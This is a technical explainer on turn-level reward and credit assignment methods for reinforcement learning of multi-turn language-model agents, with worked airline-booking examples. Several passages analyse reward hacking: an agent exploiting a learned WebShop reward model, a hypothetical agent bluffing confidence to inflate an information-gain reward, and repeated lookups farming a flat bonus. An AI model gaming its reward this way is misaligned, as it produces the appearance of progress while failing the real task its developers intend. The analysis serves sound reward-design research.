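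Agents can also game a trained reward model. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on recorded rollouts to give each turn a score between −1 and 1, so that the scores in each rollout added up to the final result. It then used GRPO to train a small Qwen2.5 model on the WebShop shopping task, with these scores as the only reward. The average score kept rising, but the success rate rose at first and then fell.

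The sum of the scores for each rollout had stopped tracking success. GRPO used this sum, so crediting the wrong turn cannot explain the decline. The reward model had learned to predict results for recorded behaviour, and the agent probably moved towards behaviour that the model overrated.

Liu and colleagues therefore use the turn scores only for exploration. A copy of the agent trains on the scores for three steps and collects rollouts. They then replace the scores on those rollouts with the real outcome reward and train the original agent on batches in which these rollouts make up an eighth of the data. The success rate on WebShop was 70.6%, compared with 65.1% for ordinary GRPO and 64.1% when the copy trained on outcome rewards instead. Each figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

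A judge's grades may also fail to improve performance. When Xie and colleagues used a language model to grade each turn of their search agent, GRPO scored 28.2%, no better than the 28.5% it reached without turn rewards. They suspect the grades were noisy.

### Information gain

If the trainer has the correct answer, the agent's own probabilities can provide a reward. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, or IGPO, applied this idea to an agent that answers questions using a web search engine. For each search, the trainer appends the correct answer to the transcript so far and calculates how probable the model finds it. The agent doesn't see this answer while it works. The reward for the turn is the change in probability:

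r_t = P(answer | transcript up to turn t) − P(answer | transcript up to turn t − 1)

Here P is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which keeps long and short answers comparable. The last turn, when the agent answers, earns an outcome reward based on word overlap with the correct answer.

Suppose the probability is 0.10 before any search, 0.30 after one, 0.25 after two and 0.70 after three. The three searches get rewards of +0.20, −0.05 and +0.45. The second search's reward is negative even if the final answer is right. The rewards also differ between turns when every rollout in the group fails, so GRPO can still learn from those rollouts.

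The extra computation is modest. *A²TGPO* (2026) reports one additional pass through the model per turn, and *IG-Search* (2026), which uses a related reward for search queries, reports about 6.4% more training time.

On seven question-answering tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged an F1 score of 58.7 when trained with IGPO, compared with 51.9 with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter version improved from 32.3 to 47.6. *IG-Search* had a smaller advantage, beating the best competitor that uses a single reward per rollout by 1.6 points of exact match.

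The larger model scored 52.8 and the smaller one 34.4 when trained only on IGPO's information gain, with no reward for the final answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that their reward cannot be hacked, because an exploitable reward would quickly have caused a collapse. Final scores alone don't justify so strong a conclusion, since success in the WebShop experiment also improved for a while under a reward that the agent later exploited.

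An agent could exploit the formula without finding anything new. The transcript includes the agent's reasoning, so committing to a guess there can change the probability of an answer. Suppose the evidence makes answer A 60% likely and answer B 40% likely. If the model's probabilities match the evidence, the correct answer has an average probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the agent writes that the answer is definitely A, and the model then gives A a probability of 1, the average rises to 0.60, so bluffing earns an extra 0.08 on average. This is an argument from the formula, not an observed exploit.

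Using the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. In the same example, putting 99% on A and 1% on B lowers the average log-probability from −0.67 to −1.85, because the logarithm penalizes confident wrong answers heavily. In TIPS, Xie and colleagues' version, a frozen copy of the agent calculates the log-probability of giving any acceptable answer, and each turn's reward is proportional to the change.

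Both methods need a known answer, which rules out many conversations. *InfoPO* (2026) instead rewards a turn according to how much the resulting feedback changes the agent's next action, which it estimates by comparing the agent's behavior with and without the feedback masked. A good clarifying question would earn a reward because the user's reply changes the plan, but an irrelevant question could also earn one if the reply distracts the agent. *InfoPO* therefore combines this reward with the outcome reward, and gives the feedback-based reward more weight when the outcome rewards within a group vary too little to learn from.

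### Potential-based shaping

Redundancy penalties and once-per-call rules each block a particular way of collecting extra reward. The result that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 is more general. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives an additional reward of

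F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

that is, the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Over an episode of T turns, starting in s₁ and ending in s_(T+1), the additions telescope. Each potential gained at one turn cancels against the amount subtracted at the next, which leaves

F₁ + γ·F₂ + … + γ^(T−1)·F_T = γ^T·Φ(s_(T+1)) − Φ(s₁)

The agent doesn't control its starting state, so Φ(s₁) is the same whatever it does. If every terminal state has a potential of 0, the other term disappears. All policies then receive the same total addition, so the best policy without the additions is still best with them. If terminal potentials are not 0, the agent may have a reason other than the real reward to prefer one ending to another.

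In the airline example, the agent needs the customer's profile, the reservation and a list of flights on the right date. Let Φ be the fraction of these three items that the agent has, and take γ = 1. Each of the three lookups raises Φ by 1/3, and the agent receives a reward of 1/3. Repeating a lookup leaves Φ unchanged, so the agent receives nothing. When the episode ends, Φ returns to 0, so an agent that has gathered all three items loses 1 on its last turn. The table compares this scheme with a flat bonus of 0.3 for every lookup.

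| Episode | Outcome reward only | Plus 0.3 per lookup | Plus change in Φ, reset to 0 at the end | Plus change in Φ, never reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lookups, correct booking | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 2 |
| The same with ten repeated lookups | 1 | 4.9 | 1 | 2 |
| Three lookups, no booking | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| The same with ten repeated lookups | 0 | 3.9 | 0 | 1 |

With the flat bonus, an agent that repeats its lookups and never books a flight earns about twice as much reward as one that completes the task in four turns. Repeated lookups earn nothing extra under the potential-based reward when γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, each repeat would slightly reduce the reward, because it adds 0.9·Φ − Φ = −0.1·Φ.

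The last column shows why the terminal condition matters. Suppose the customer already knows the flight number, so the agent could skip the search and book at once. If the potential isn't reset when the episode ends, the agent earns 1.67 by booking immediately and 2 by making the unnecessary search first. With the reset, it earns 1 either way. A trainer who stops episodes at a turn limit must reset the potential there too, or the agent can keep the extra reward by continuing until the limit.

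The flat bonus is a change in potential, with Φ equal to 0.3 times the number of lookups so far. The agent can exploit it because the accumulated bonus is never subtracted. If Φ were reset to zero at the end of the episode, the bonus would leave the best policy unchanged, though it would still be a poor guide to which lookup to make.

A learned score can also serve as a potential, as in Su, Vandyke and colleagues' dialogue system. In a fully observable task, errors in the score can then slow learning but not change the best policy. But in the WebShop experiment, the learned scores were the whole reward, so nothing cancelled their errors.

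### Does information gain have the same guarantee?

Information gain telescopes in the same way, with the probability of the correct answer as the potential and γ = 1. In the search example, the rewards of 0.20, −0.05 and 0.45 add up to 0.60, which is the final probability of 0.70 minus the initial 0.10. An agent cannot increase its total reward by lowering the probability and then raising it back, because the negative and positive rewards cancel.

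IGPO doesn't meet the terminal condition of the 1999 guarantee. It stops measuring before the answer turn, so the agent keeps the reward it has accumulated for confidence. The agent therefore maximises its outcome score plus its confidence in the correct answer just before it replies. Suppose one policy has an average F1 of 0.70 and an average probability of 0.50 before the answer, and another has 0.65 and 0.60. IGPO favours the second policy because its sum is higher (1.25 against 1.20), although its answers are worse. This may seldom matter, since accuracy and confidence in the correct answer usually rise together, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

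TIPS sets the final potential to 0, so the return from any turn equals the ordinary return minus a quantity that depends only on the state before that turn. This quantity is the same for every action available in that state, so the true advantages don't change. In effect, the potential provides part of the baseline that the critic would otherwise have to estimate.

With Qwen2.5-7B, TIPS scored 41.7% against PPO's 37.3%. But the guarantee covers only the best possible policy, not whether training gets closer to it. When Xie and colleagues replaced the frozen copy of the agent with a different model, the score fell to 30.0% or 29.0%, well below PPO without shaping. With Qwen3-4B, moderate added rewards improved on PPO by 7.3%, while large ones made the result 3.4% worse. In theory, neither replacing the frozen copy nor changing the size of the rewards alters the best policy. Modecrua and colleagues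 instead calibrate their turn rewards against task success.

TIPS uses PPO. Basic GRPO instead adds up all the rewards in a rollout and subtracts the group mean. With γ = 1 and a terminal potential of 0, the shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₁), which is the same for every rollout of a task, so subtracting the mean removes it. The guarantee still holds, but the shaping has no effect.

IGPO keeps the turns separate. It pools all the turn rewards from all the rollouts in a group, subtracts their mean *m* from each reward and divides by their standard deviation σ. Only then does it add up the results from each turn to the end. With γ = 1, which Wang and colleagues used, the advantage of turn *t* in a rollout of T turns is

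A_t = (r_t + … + r_T − (T − t + 1)·m) / σ

This subtracts the mean once for every remaining turn. If all rollouts have the same length, the subtraction is the same for all at a given turn and does no harm. But agents can choose to search again, and *A²TGPO* defines the same scheme for rollouts of different lengths. When *m* is positive, a search that raises the probability by less than *m* counts against the rollout, unless it also improves later rewards. A turn that achieves nothing counts in the rollout's favour when *m* is negative.

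In the airline example, this can undo the benefit of the potential. Suppose two rollouts both end in a wrong booking, with an outcome reward of −1, and the potential resets to 0 at the end. One makes the three lookups and then the booking, for rewards of ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and −2. The other repeats the customer lookup at turn two, for rewards of ⅓, 0, ⅓, ⅓ and −2. Both have a return of −1.33 from turn two onwards. But normalizing each reward by the pooled mean (−0.22) and standard deviation (0.96) before summing gives turn two an advantage of −0.70 in the shorter rollout and −0.46 in the longer one. Training therefore discourages the useful lookup more strongly than the repeat, even though the repeat earned no reward.

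The guarantee no longer holds under this order of operations when rollouts differ in length. Adding up the rewards first, then subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's next action, avoids the distortion because the baseline is subtracted only once. Dividing by the group's standard deviation afterwards changes how much that task counts in the update, but not how its rollouts rank.

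## How do per-turn rewards become an update to the model?

Training changes a language model by making the turns it wrote more or less likely. For each turn *k*, the algorithm calculates the direction that would raise the turn's probability, written ∇log π(a_k | s_k), and multiplies it by a weight W_k. Leaving clipping aside, the update is the sum over all turns:

Σ_k W_k · ∇log π(a_k | s_k)

A reward can affect the model only through these weights. Methods for using turn-level rewards differ mainly in which rewards they count towards a turn's weight and what baseline they subtract.

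### Why the same total trains differently

With merged rewards, W_k is the total for the whole episode, including rewards the agent had already earned before turn *k*. With per-turn rewards, it counts only the rewards from turn *k* onwards. Over enough rollouts, both give the same average update. Any number *b* that is already settled when the agent chooses its action contributes nothing on average:

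E[b·∇log π(a | s)] = b·Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = b·∇1 = 0

Rewards from earlier turns are already fixed when the model chooses an action, and the probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1, so those rewards cancel out of the update on average.

Merging per-turn rewards into one episode total credits each turn with rewards from earlier turns, which it cannot affect. With a small number of rollouts, those earlier rewards add noise, and they add the most at late turns. Suppose an episode has ten turns whose rewards vary independently and by the same amount. At the last turn, the total has ten times the variance of the one reward that turn can still affect. At the first turn, merging adds no noise because every reward is still to come.

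*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this problem a bias, because GRPO's group mean is a baseline for the start of the task. The advantage estimate is wrong at any given turn, but the error depends only on what happened before that turn. It therefore makes the update noisier without changing its average direction, at least before clipping and division by the group's standard deviation.

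A perfect critic would remove the difference between merged and per-turn rewards. Let B_k be the rewards that the agent has earned before turn *k*. If the trainer holds them back until the end, the correct prediction at turn *k* is V(s_k) + B_k, because the agent has still to receive B_k. With no discounting, the temporal-difference error for an intermediate turn is then

(V(s_(k+1)) + B_k + r_k) − (V(s_k) + B_k) = r_k + V(s_(k+1)) − V(s_k)

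which is the same error as with per-turn rewards. But a real critic would have to learn to keep a running total of rewards it has not yet seen. Paying each reward at its own turn spares it that work.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the timing matters by training agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several phone and computer applications. A set of automatic checks decides whether each task is complete, and the researchers ran these checks after every turn instead of only at the end. A turn's reward was half the change in the fraction of checks passed. In their example, a user wants to move a wake-up alarm and turn off the two other alarms. One agent only reads the list and declares the task complete. Another moves the alarm and turns off one of the others. Both get an outcome reward of 0, but if there are three checks, each of the second agent's changes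 earns 0.17.

A merged version of the training added the final progress to the outcome and gave every turn in a rollout the same advantage, as GRPO does. ProCredit used the same total for each rollout but added a second term to each turn's advantage, the return from that turn onwards minus the average return over all turns of all rollouts of the task. This term makes a turn's advantage exceed the next turn's by the reward earned in the earlier turn. On tasks that used familiar applications, ProCredit completed 71.5% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 65.4% for the merged version. The gap was 3.4 points at 9 billion parameters and 2.2 at 35 billion. The merged version did not consistently improve on plain GRPO.

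Each figure is an average of three training runs, and at 9 billion parameters the standard deviations were about 2.5 points for both methods. The methods also differ in more than timing, because ProCredit's second term includes the outcome reward again, which gives success and failure more weight than in the merged version. Still, ProCredit scored higher at all three model sizes and on a second test set with unfamiliar applications, where it led by 1.7 to 5.1 points.

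### Four rollouts under MT-GRPO

MT-GRPO, the per-turn version of GRPO, first appeared in an earlier version of Wei and colleagues' paper, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*. In their two-turn Wikipedia task, the search earned 0.2 if it ran without an error and another 0.5 if the result contained an accepted answer. They standardised this reward within the group, standardised the outcome reward separately, and combined them:

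A_(i,1) = Â_i + w·Ô_i  and  A_(i,2) = Ô_i

where Â_i is the standardised reward for the search in rollout *i*, Ô_i is the standardised outcome, and *w* is a weight. For K turns, the same idea gives

A_(i,k) = Â_(i,k) + w·Â_(i,k+1) + … + w^(K−1−k)·Â_(i,K−1) + w^(K−k)·Ô_i

for every turn before the last, which gets Ô_i alone. The weight works like a discount factor, applied to advantages instead of rewards.

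In a simplified, three-turn version of the airline task, the agent looks up the customer, looks up the booking and then changes the flight. It makes four attempts. It finds the right customer in the first two, so the first-turn rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. It finds the right booking in the first and third, so the second-turn rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0. It makes the correct change only in the first, so the outcomes are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

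Both sets of turn rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so a reward of 1 becomes +1 and a reward of 0 becomes −1. One of the four outcomes is a success, so their mean (0.25) and population standard deviation (0.433) are the same as in the earlier GRPO example. The success therefore becomes +1.73 and each failure becomes −0.58.

| Rollout | First turn, standardised | Second turn, standardised | Outcome, standardised |
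|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −0.58 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −0.58 |

Plain GRPO on the outcome uses only the last column, so the second rollout gets −0.58 at every turn, including the correct customer lookup. Merging each rollout's rewards into one total doesn't help much. The totals are 3, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.09, so the second rollout gets −0.23 at every turn. The fourth rollout's last turn gets −1.15, five times the second rollout's penalty for the same failed booking.

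MT-GRPO calculates the second rollout's advantages separately. With a weight of 1, they are:

- Turn 1: 1 + (−1) + (−0.58) = −0.58
- Turn 2: −1 + (−0.58) = −1.58
- Turn 3: −0.58

The correct customer lookup still gets −0.58, because the failed booking lookup cancels its own reward and leaves only the outcome. With a weight of 0.5:

- Turn 1: 1 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−0.58) = +0.36
- Turn 2: −1 + 0.5 × (−0.58) = −1.29
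- Turn 3: −0.58

Training now makes the correct lookup more likely. The same calculation for all four rollouts gives the following advantages.

| Rollout | Turn 1, weight 1 | Turn 2, weight 1 | Turn 1, weight 0.5 | Turn 2, weight 0.5 | Turn 3, either weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.73 | +2.73 | +1.93 | +1.87 | +1.73 |
| 2 | −0.58 | −1.58 | +0.36 | −1.29 | −0.58 |
| 3 | −0.58 | +0.42 | −0.64 | +0.71 | −0.58 |
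| 4 | −2.58 | −1.58 | −1.64 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

With a weight of 1, the update as a whole still favours correct customer lookups, because the first turn's advantage averages +1.58 over the two rollouts with a correct lookup and −1.58 over the two with a wrong one. The problem is that the two correct lookups get very different advantages, 2.15 above and below their average. A weight of 0.5 lowers that average to +1.14 but shrinks the spread much more, to 0.79 above and below.

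With a lower weight, the agent learns less from distant consequences. At 0.5, the outcome counts for a quarter of its usual amount two turns earlier, and almost none of it would reach the first turn of a 40-turn episode. Training would keep reinforcing a lookup that scored well but led the agent into trouble much later. Modecrua and colleagues write MT-GRPO with a weight of 1 and found that the outcome could then reverse the sign of a turn's own advantage, as it did here.

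Standardising also discards the size of the turn rewards. If the customer lookup earned 0.1 instead of 1, its standard deviation would shrink in proportion, so its standardised reward would still be ±1. A designer therefore can't reduce a turn reward's importance by making it smaller, unless several rewards share the same turn, as in the Wikipedia experiment. In that experiment, MT-GRPO answered 50% of questions exactly right, compared with 33% for merged rewards.

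Some methods use only the turn's own reward, which is equivalent to setting the weight to 0 and leaving out the outcome. *MTDrive* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to plan a car's path. The model proposes a path, receives a list of problems such as a likely collision, and revises the path for up to six turns. Each draft path is a complete answer, so a simulator can score it independently of the others. Standardising each draft's score against drafts at the same turn in other rollouts gave 95.2 on a driving benchmark, compared with 94.2 for GRPO on the drafts' average score. Pooling the drafts from all turns before standardising raised the benchmark result to 96.2. A first draft gets no credit for making a good second draft easier. This probably does little harm when the drafts all attempt the same thing, but in the airline task a lookup is useful almost entirely because of what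 it makes possible later.

### Comparing turns that start from different situations

The calculation above compares the second turns of the four rollouts, even though two of the agents had the right customer's profile at that point and two did not. Wei and colleagues' general version of MT-GRPO avoids this mismatch by sampling the turns in each group from the same state. The agent writes G first turns, then G second turns after each of those, and so on. The last turn needs no group because it gets only the outcome advantage, so K turns require G^(K−1) rollouts. With groups of four, a three-turn task requires 16 rollouts and a ten-turn task requires 262,144. The method also requires all rollouts to have the same number of turns.

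In the two-turn Wikipedia task, G^(K−1) equals G, because every rollout starts from the same question. The problem arises only with longer tasks, so most methods for those tasks compare turns at the same position, which takes less compute.

To see the error, suppose the right profile lists the customer's reservations, so an agent with it finds the booking 90% of the time. An agent with the wrong profile succeeds only 10% of the time, perhaps by asking the customer for the reservation number. If half the agents have the right profile and half have the wrong one, the average second-turn reward is 0.5. The table shows the advantages before dividing by the standard deviation.

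| Profile | Booking lookup | Compared with the same state | Compared with the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Succeeds | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Right | Fails | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Succeeds | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | Fails | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The comparison that takes less compute adds 0.4 to every advantage after the right profile and subtracts 0.4 after the wrong one, so it gives far too much credit for a routine success and too little for an impressive recovery. This shift reflects the first turn, but training applies it to the second.

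The gap between success and failure is still 1 in both situations. The extra 0.4 is fixed before the second turn begins, so it cancels on average for the same reason that past rewards do. This is why ProCredit can subtract one average from turns with different histories. But the extra reward cancels poorly in a single update based on four or eight rollouts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happened to write in a favourable situation. *RTPO* (2026) proves that comparing turns from the same state gives a smaller mean squared error whenever the values of those states differ, and that the improvement depends on how much those values vary, which can be a great deal in a long task.

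Turns at the same position are also not always comparable. The third turn may be a flight search in one rollout and a message asking for the customer's ID in another, so their rewards measure different things. When episodes have different lengths, fewer rollouts reach the later positions. If only one rollout reaches a position, its turn there has no others to be compared with, so that turn's own standardised reward is 0 however good or bad it was.

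A trainer can compare turns from the same state without sampling exponentially many turns if each turn can receive its full score immediately. *TL-GRPO* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to choose component values for analogue circuits. A simulator scores each design, and only the best design in the episode counts. The method samples one complete episode, then goes back to each of its T turns, where the agent writes G alternatives with the same history. None of the alternatives has to continue to the end of the episode, so this takes about G × T turns, the same as G ordinary rollouts.

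The same shortcut wouldn't work for an airline agent whose lookups had to be judged by the final booking, because every alternative would have to continue until the end of the conversation. With ten turns and four alternatives at each, the trainer would have to generate 220 turns, compared with 40 for four ordinary rollouts. It would also need to restore the database and the simulated customer to their earlier state each time. Even for circuits, scoring each design alone gives a poor design no credit for showing the agent how the circuit responds, which can lead to a better design.

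### Discounted returns in GTPO

Group turn policy optimisation, or GTPO, adds up the rewards before standardising them. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) used it to train models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code, with at most three turns. For each turn they calculate the discounted return R_(i,k), using the formula from the airline example. They then pool the returns of all turns in all rollouts and standardise them together:

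A_(i,k) = (R_(i,k) − mean of all returns) / (standard deviation of all returns)

With γ = 0.9 and the outcome as the third turn's reward, the first of the four airline attempts has returns of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 at turn one, 1.9 at turn two and 1 at turn three. The second attempt's returns are 1, 0 and 0, the third's are 0.9, 1 and 0, and the fourth's are all 0. These 12 returns have a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.85. Subtracting the mean from each return and dividing by the standard deviation gives the second attempt +0.34 for its correct customer lookup and −0.83 for each of its other turns.

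The wrong lookup in the third rollout, however, gets +0.22, both because the agent recovered at the next turn and because early turns have more rewards ahead of them than late ones but share the same baseline. In this example, the average advantage is +0.52 at turn one and −0.54 at turn three. As with unlike states, this shift adds noise but cancels over many rollouts. A separate mean for each turn position would remove most of that noise.

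Unlike MT-GRPO, GTPO keeps the relative sizes of the rewards. Ding and colleagues subtract 0.1 for each turn with a format error and give 1 for a correct final answer, so a format error remains minor compared with a correct answer. They also give failed rollouts up to 0.5, depending on how similar their code is to the code in successful rollouts of the same problem. If no rollout succeeds, there is no code to compare with, so the reward stays at 0.

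With Qwen2.5-7B, GTPO averaged 51.3% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 49.8% for GRPO. Discounting doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In separate runs on two of the problem sets, GRPO averaged 43.9%. Turn-level rewards raised this to 46.2%, adding the discount lowered it to 45.3%, and adding the similarity reward raised it to 46.9%. Ding and colleagues also report that γ = 0.9 worked better than γ = 1. But their scores for γ = 1 are identical to those of the run without the similarity reward, while their scores for γ = 0.9 match the full method, so that comparison appears to have changed both the discount and the similarity reward.

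Discounting matters more in longer episodes. Ma and colleagues found that discounting made their agents finish sooner and fail more of the hard AppWorld tasks, and that undiscounted returns worked better at all three model sizes. When they used the same progress rewards with another method at its default discount of 0.95, the largest model completed 57% of tasks, compared with 75% for GRPO without progress rewards. They attribute the lower score to the discount.

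Modecrua and colleagues combine the two approaches. They standardise the discounted returns (γ = 0.9), then add the standardised outcome with a weight of 0.3. This limits the outcome's influence on early turns without removing it.

### Letting a critic spread the reward

MT-PPO does not require groups of rollouts. It assigns each turn's reward to the turn's last token and the outcome reward to the last token of the episode. Generalised advantage estimation then uses these rewards and the critic's value estimates to compute an advantage for each token.

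The arithmetic is easier to follow with one prediction per turn. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 1.25 at the start of the second airline attempt, which is the average total for the group. After the right profile arrives, it predicts that the remaining turns will earn 1.0. After the failed booking lookup, it predicts 0.1. With γ = 1, the temporal-difference errors are:

- Turn 1: 1 + 1.0 − 1.25 = +0.75
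- Turn 2: 0 + 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.9
- Turn 3: 0 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.1

With λ = 0, these errors are the advantages, so the correct lookup gets credit and the second turn gets most of the blame. With λ = 1, the first turn's advantage is the sum of all three errors, or −0.25. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.75 − 0.45 − 0.025 = +0.275. The parameter λ works much like the weight in MT-GRPO, but a lower λ need not make the agent short-sighted. If the first turn had left the agent with poor prospects, an accurate critic would have lowered its prediction immediately, and the turn would have lost credit even with λ = 0.

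In practice, λ applies to every token. At λ = 0.95, an error 200 tokens away is multiplied by about 0.00004, so almost no credit passes between turns except through the critic's predictions. The same calculation spreads credit within a turn. If the critic's prediction jumps when the agent writes the correct date in a search call, the date's tokens get most of the credit, even though the reward arrives on the last token of the call.

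MT-PPO compares each turn with a critic's prediction for the agent's actual situation, so it does not need same-state groups, which require exponentially many rollouts and episodes of equal length. However, it depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic in the example had still predicted 1.0 after the failed booking lookup, then with λ = 0 the second turn would have got an advantage of 0 and the third turn −1.0.

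MT-PPO treats an episode as one long text. Wei and colleagues also describe turn-decomposed PPO, which trains on each turn as a separate example, so a three-turn episode becomes three examples. The third example has the conversation up to that point as its prompt and only the last turn as its response.

Splitting a transcript into one example per turn is useful when the agent doesn't see the whole transcript. Some systems delete earlier reasoning or shorten old tool results before each new turn, and a separate example can reproduce exactly the context the model had when it wrote its reply. But splitting can take much more compute, because the model processes the early turns again in every later example. If the turns are equally long and the trainer deletes nothing, splitting a ten-turn transcript takes 5.5 times as many tokens as keeping it whole.

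The trainer must also keep the examples linked when it calculates advantages. If it used only each example's own reward, the customer lookup would get no credit for making the booking possible. To keep that credit, the trainer can end the calculation for one example with the critic's prediction for the next example's prompt.

### Separate critics for turns and sales

Rewards for individual turns and for whole conversations can differ widely in size. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, where they trained a sales agent for the Chinese company Meituan. The session reward depends on whether the customer agrees to buy and whether the agent breaks any rules, such as the one against false promises. The turn reward is highest for replies of about 30 tokens and falls to −2 for bad ones. The researchers meant to penalise both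 repetition and copying from the sales script, but as written, their formula penalises only replies that do both.

Yang and colleagues argue that when these rewards are added, the smaller one has little effect on the update. Suppose the session advantages have a standard deviation of 10 and the turn advantages have a standard deviation of 1. Standardising their sum divides both by about 10, which leaves the turn part with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their method, Dual-Horizon Credit Assignment (DuCA), uses a separate critic for each kind of reward. It standardises the two sets of advantages separately, so that each has a standard deviation of 1 whatever its original scale, and then adds them with equal weight.

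In conversations with simulated customers, the DuCA agent made a sale 24.4% of the time, compared with 22.9% for GRPO and 22.2% for the model before reinforcement learning. Repetition between its replies was 2.7%, compared with 15.3% for GRPO. GDPO, another method that standardises different rewards separately, had a better compliance score than DuCA (68.5 against 66.7) but made a sale 22.5% of the time.

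Most of DuCA's advantage over GRPO remained when the researchers added the session and turn rewards together before standardising. This version made a sale 24.1% of the time, so standardising the rewards separately accounts for about 0.3 of the 1.6 points. Separate standardisation did raise the compliance score from 64.1 to 66.7, but repetition was lower without it, at 1.7%. Repetition should have been higher if the session reward had been suppressing the turn reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that explanation. Yang and colleagues suggest that the turn rewards diluted the session reward in this version, which is the reverse of their original argument.

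The sales figures also come from a language-model judge, which labeled whether each simulated customer wanted to buy. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real conversion rates across 50 product categories and customer types. This is good evidence that the simulator separates easy sales from hard ones, but weaker evidence about a difference of one or two points between training methods, because an agent can learn habits that work on simulated customers but not on real ones.

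## How can turns be credited when only the final result is scored?

MT-GRPO needs a score for every turn, but many tasks, including those in τ-bench, provide only one score per episode. A trainer can estimate what each turn contributed by having the agent attempt the same task several times, because its choices and results vary between attempts. One approach compares attempts that passed through the same situation. Others train a model to predict the result from a partial conversation, or have a language model divide up the credit afterwards. All of these methods estimate a turn's contribution indirectly, and each relies on an assumption about how the episode would have gone if the agent had acted differently.

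### Comparing actions from the same state

Feng and colleagues introduced group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO) in 2025. It applies GRPO's group comparison at two levels. As Zhang describes it, an outer comparison ranks whole rollouts, and an inner comparison ranks actions taken from the same state. For the inner comparison, the trainer calculates the discounted return that followed each action and subtracts the average for all actions taken from that state. It then adds this turn-level advantage to the episode-level one. GiGPO needs neither a critic nor extra rollouts, because it regroups the rollouts GRPO already collects.

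Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the flight change, and only a correct final booking earns a reward of 1.

1. The agent finds the right customer, finds the booking, searches the right date and makes the change.
2. It finds the right customer and booking, but searches the wrong date and books the wrong flight.
3. It looks up the wrong customer, carries on with that customer's booking and fails.
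4. It looks up the same wrong customer, notices, looks up the right one, and then does everything correctly, finishing in five turns.

Here, two states count as the same if the database's latest reply is the same. The table shows the turn-level advantages with γ = 0.95, before division by the standard deviation. States that appear in only one attempt get 0, and so does the final booking in attempts 1 and 4, because both earned the same return from the same list of flights.

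| Shared state | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | Right customer: +0.44 | Right customer: −0.42 | Wrong customer: −0.42 | Wrong customer: +0.40 |
| Wrong customer's profile | – | – | Carries on: −0.43 | Looks up again: +0.43 |
| Right customer's profile | Finds booking: +0.30 | Finds booking: −0.60 | – | Finds booking: +0.30 |
| Right booking | Right date: +0.32 | Wrong date: −0.63 | – | Right date: +0.32 |

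The last row separates the good searches from the bad one, even though attempt 4 reached that state a turn later than the others. The second row gives credit for recovering from a mistake. The first row is almost useless because one agent with the right customer failed later and one with the wrong customer recovered. The two correct lookups average only +0.01, and showing that they help would take more attempts.

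Credit for a single turn in a single attempt is still poor. Once the episode-level advantage (+1 for success, −1 for failure) is added, the correct booking lookup in attempt 2 gets −1.60, nearly the same as the −1.63 for the wrong search. The two turns are treated differently only across attempts. Two successful attempts made the same lookup, which pushes its probability back up, but no successful attempt searched the wrong date from that state.

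GiGPO outperformed GRPO on two common tests of agents. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B completed 89.5% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, when trained with GiGPO and 79.8% when trained with GRPO. On WebShop, the scores were 74.8% and 67.2%. The benefit was less consistent in *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a version of Sokoban with pictures. With a sparse reward, GiGPO solved 63.8% of the puzzles and GRPO 28.7%, but with a dense reward GiGPO solved 47.7% and GRPO 60.9%.

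The method depends on what counts as the same state. In the flight example, the customer in attempt 4 may have become impatient after the mix-up, but the database's reply doesn't show this. Matching on the whole conversation would account for that, but attempt 4 would then have no match after its second turn.

### Comparing states that are merely similar

Exact matches can be scarce. Fang and colleagues measured how often an ALFWorld state had no match in any other rollout, and found that this applied to 36% of steps early in training and 30% later on. Those steps get no turn-level advantage at all. In their method, ProxMO, the baseline is a weighted average over all rollouts of the same task, with the most similar states counting most:

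B_i = Σ_j w_ij · R_j, where w_ij is proportional to exp(sim(i, j) / 0.1)

Here R_j is the discounted return in rollout *j* from the turn in question onwards, and sim(i, j) measures the overlap in wording between the two states, giving more weight to rare words. Similarity ranges from 0, when the states have no words in common, to 1, when their wording matches.

ProxMO completed 90.6% of ALFWorld tasks with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 94.5% with the 7-billion-parameter version, compared with 85.2% and 89.5% for GiGPO. On WebShop, its gains over GiGPO were 4.8 and 1.7 points, respectively. ProxMO's calculation added about 1% to training time.

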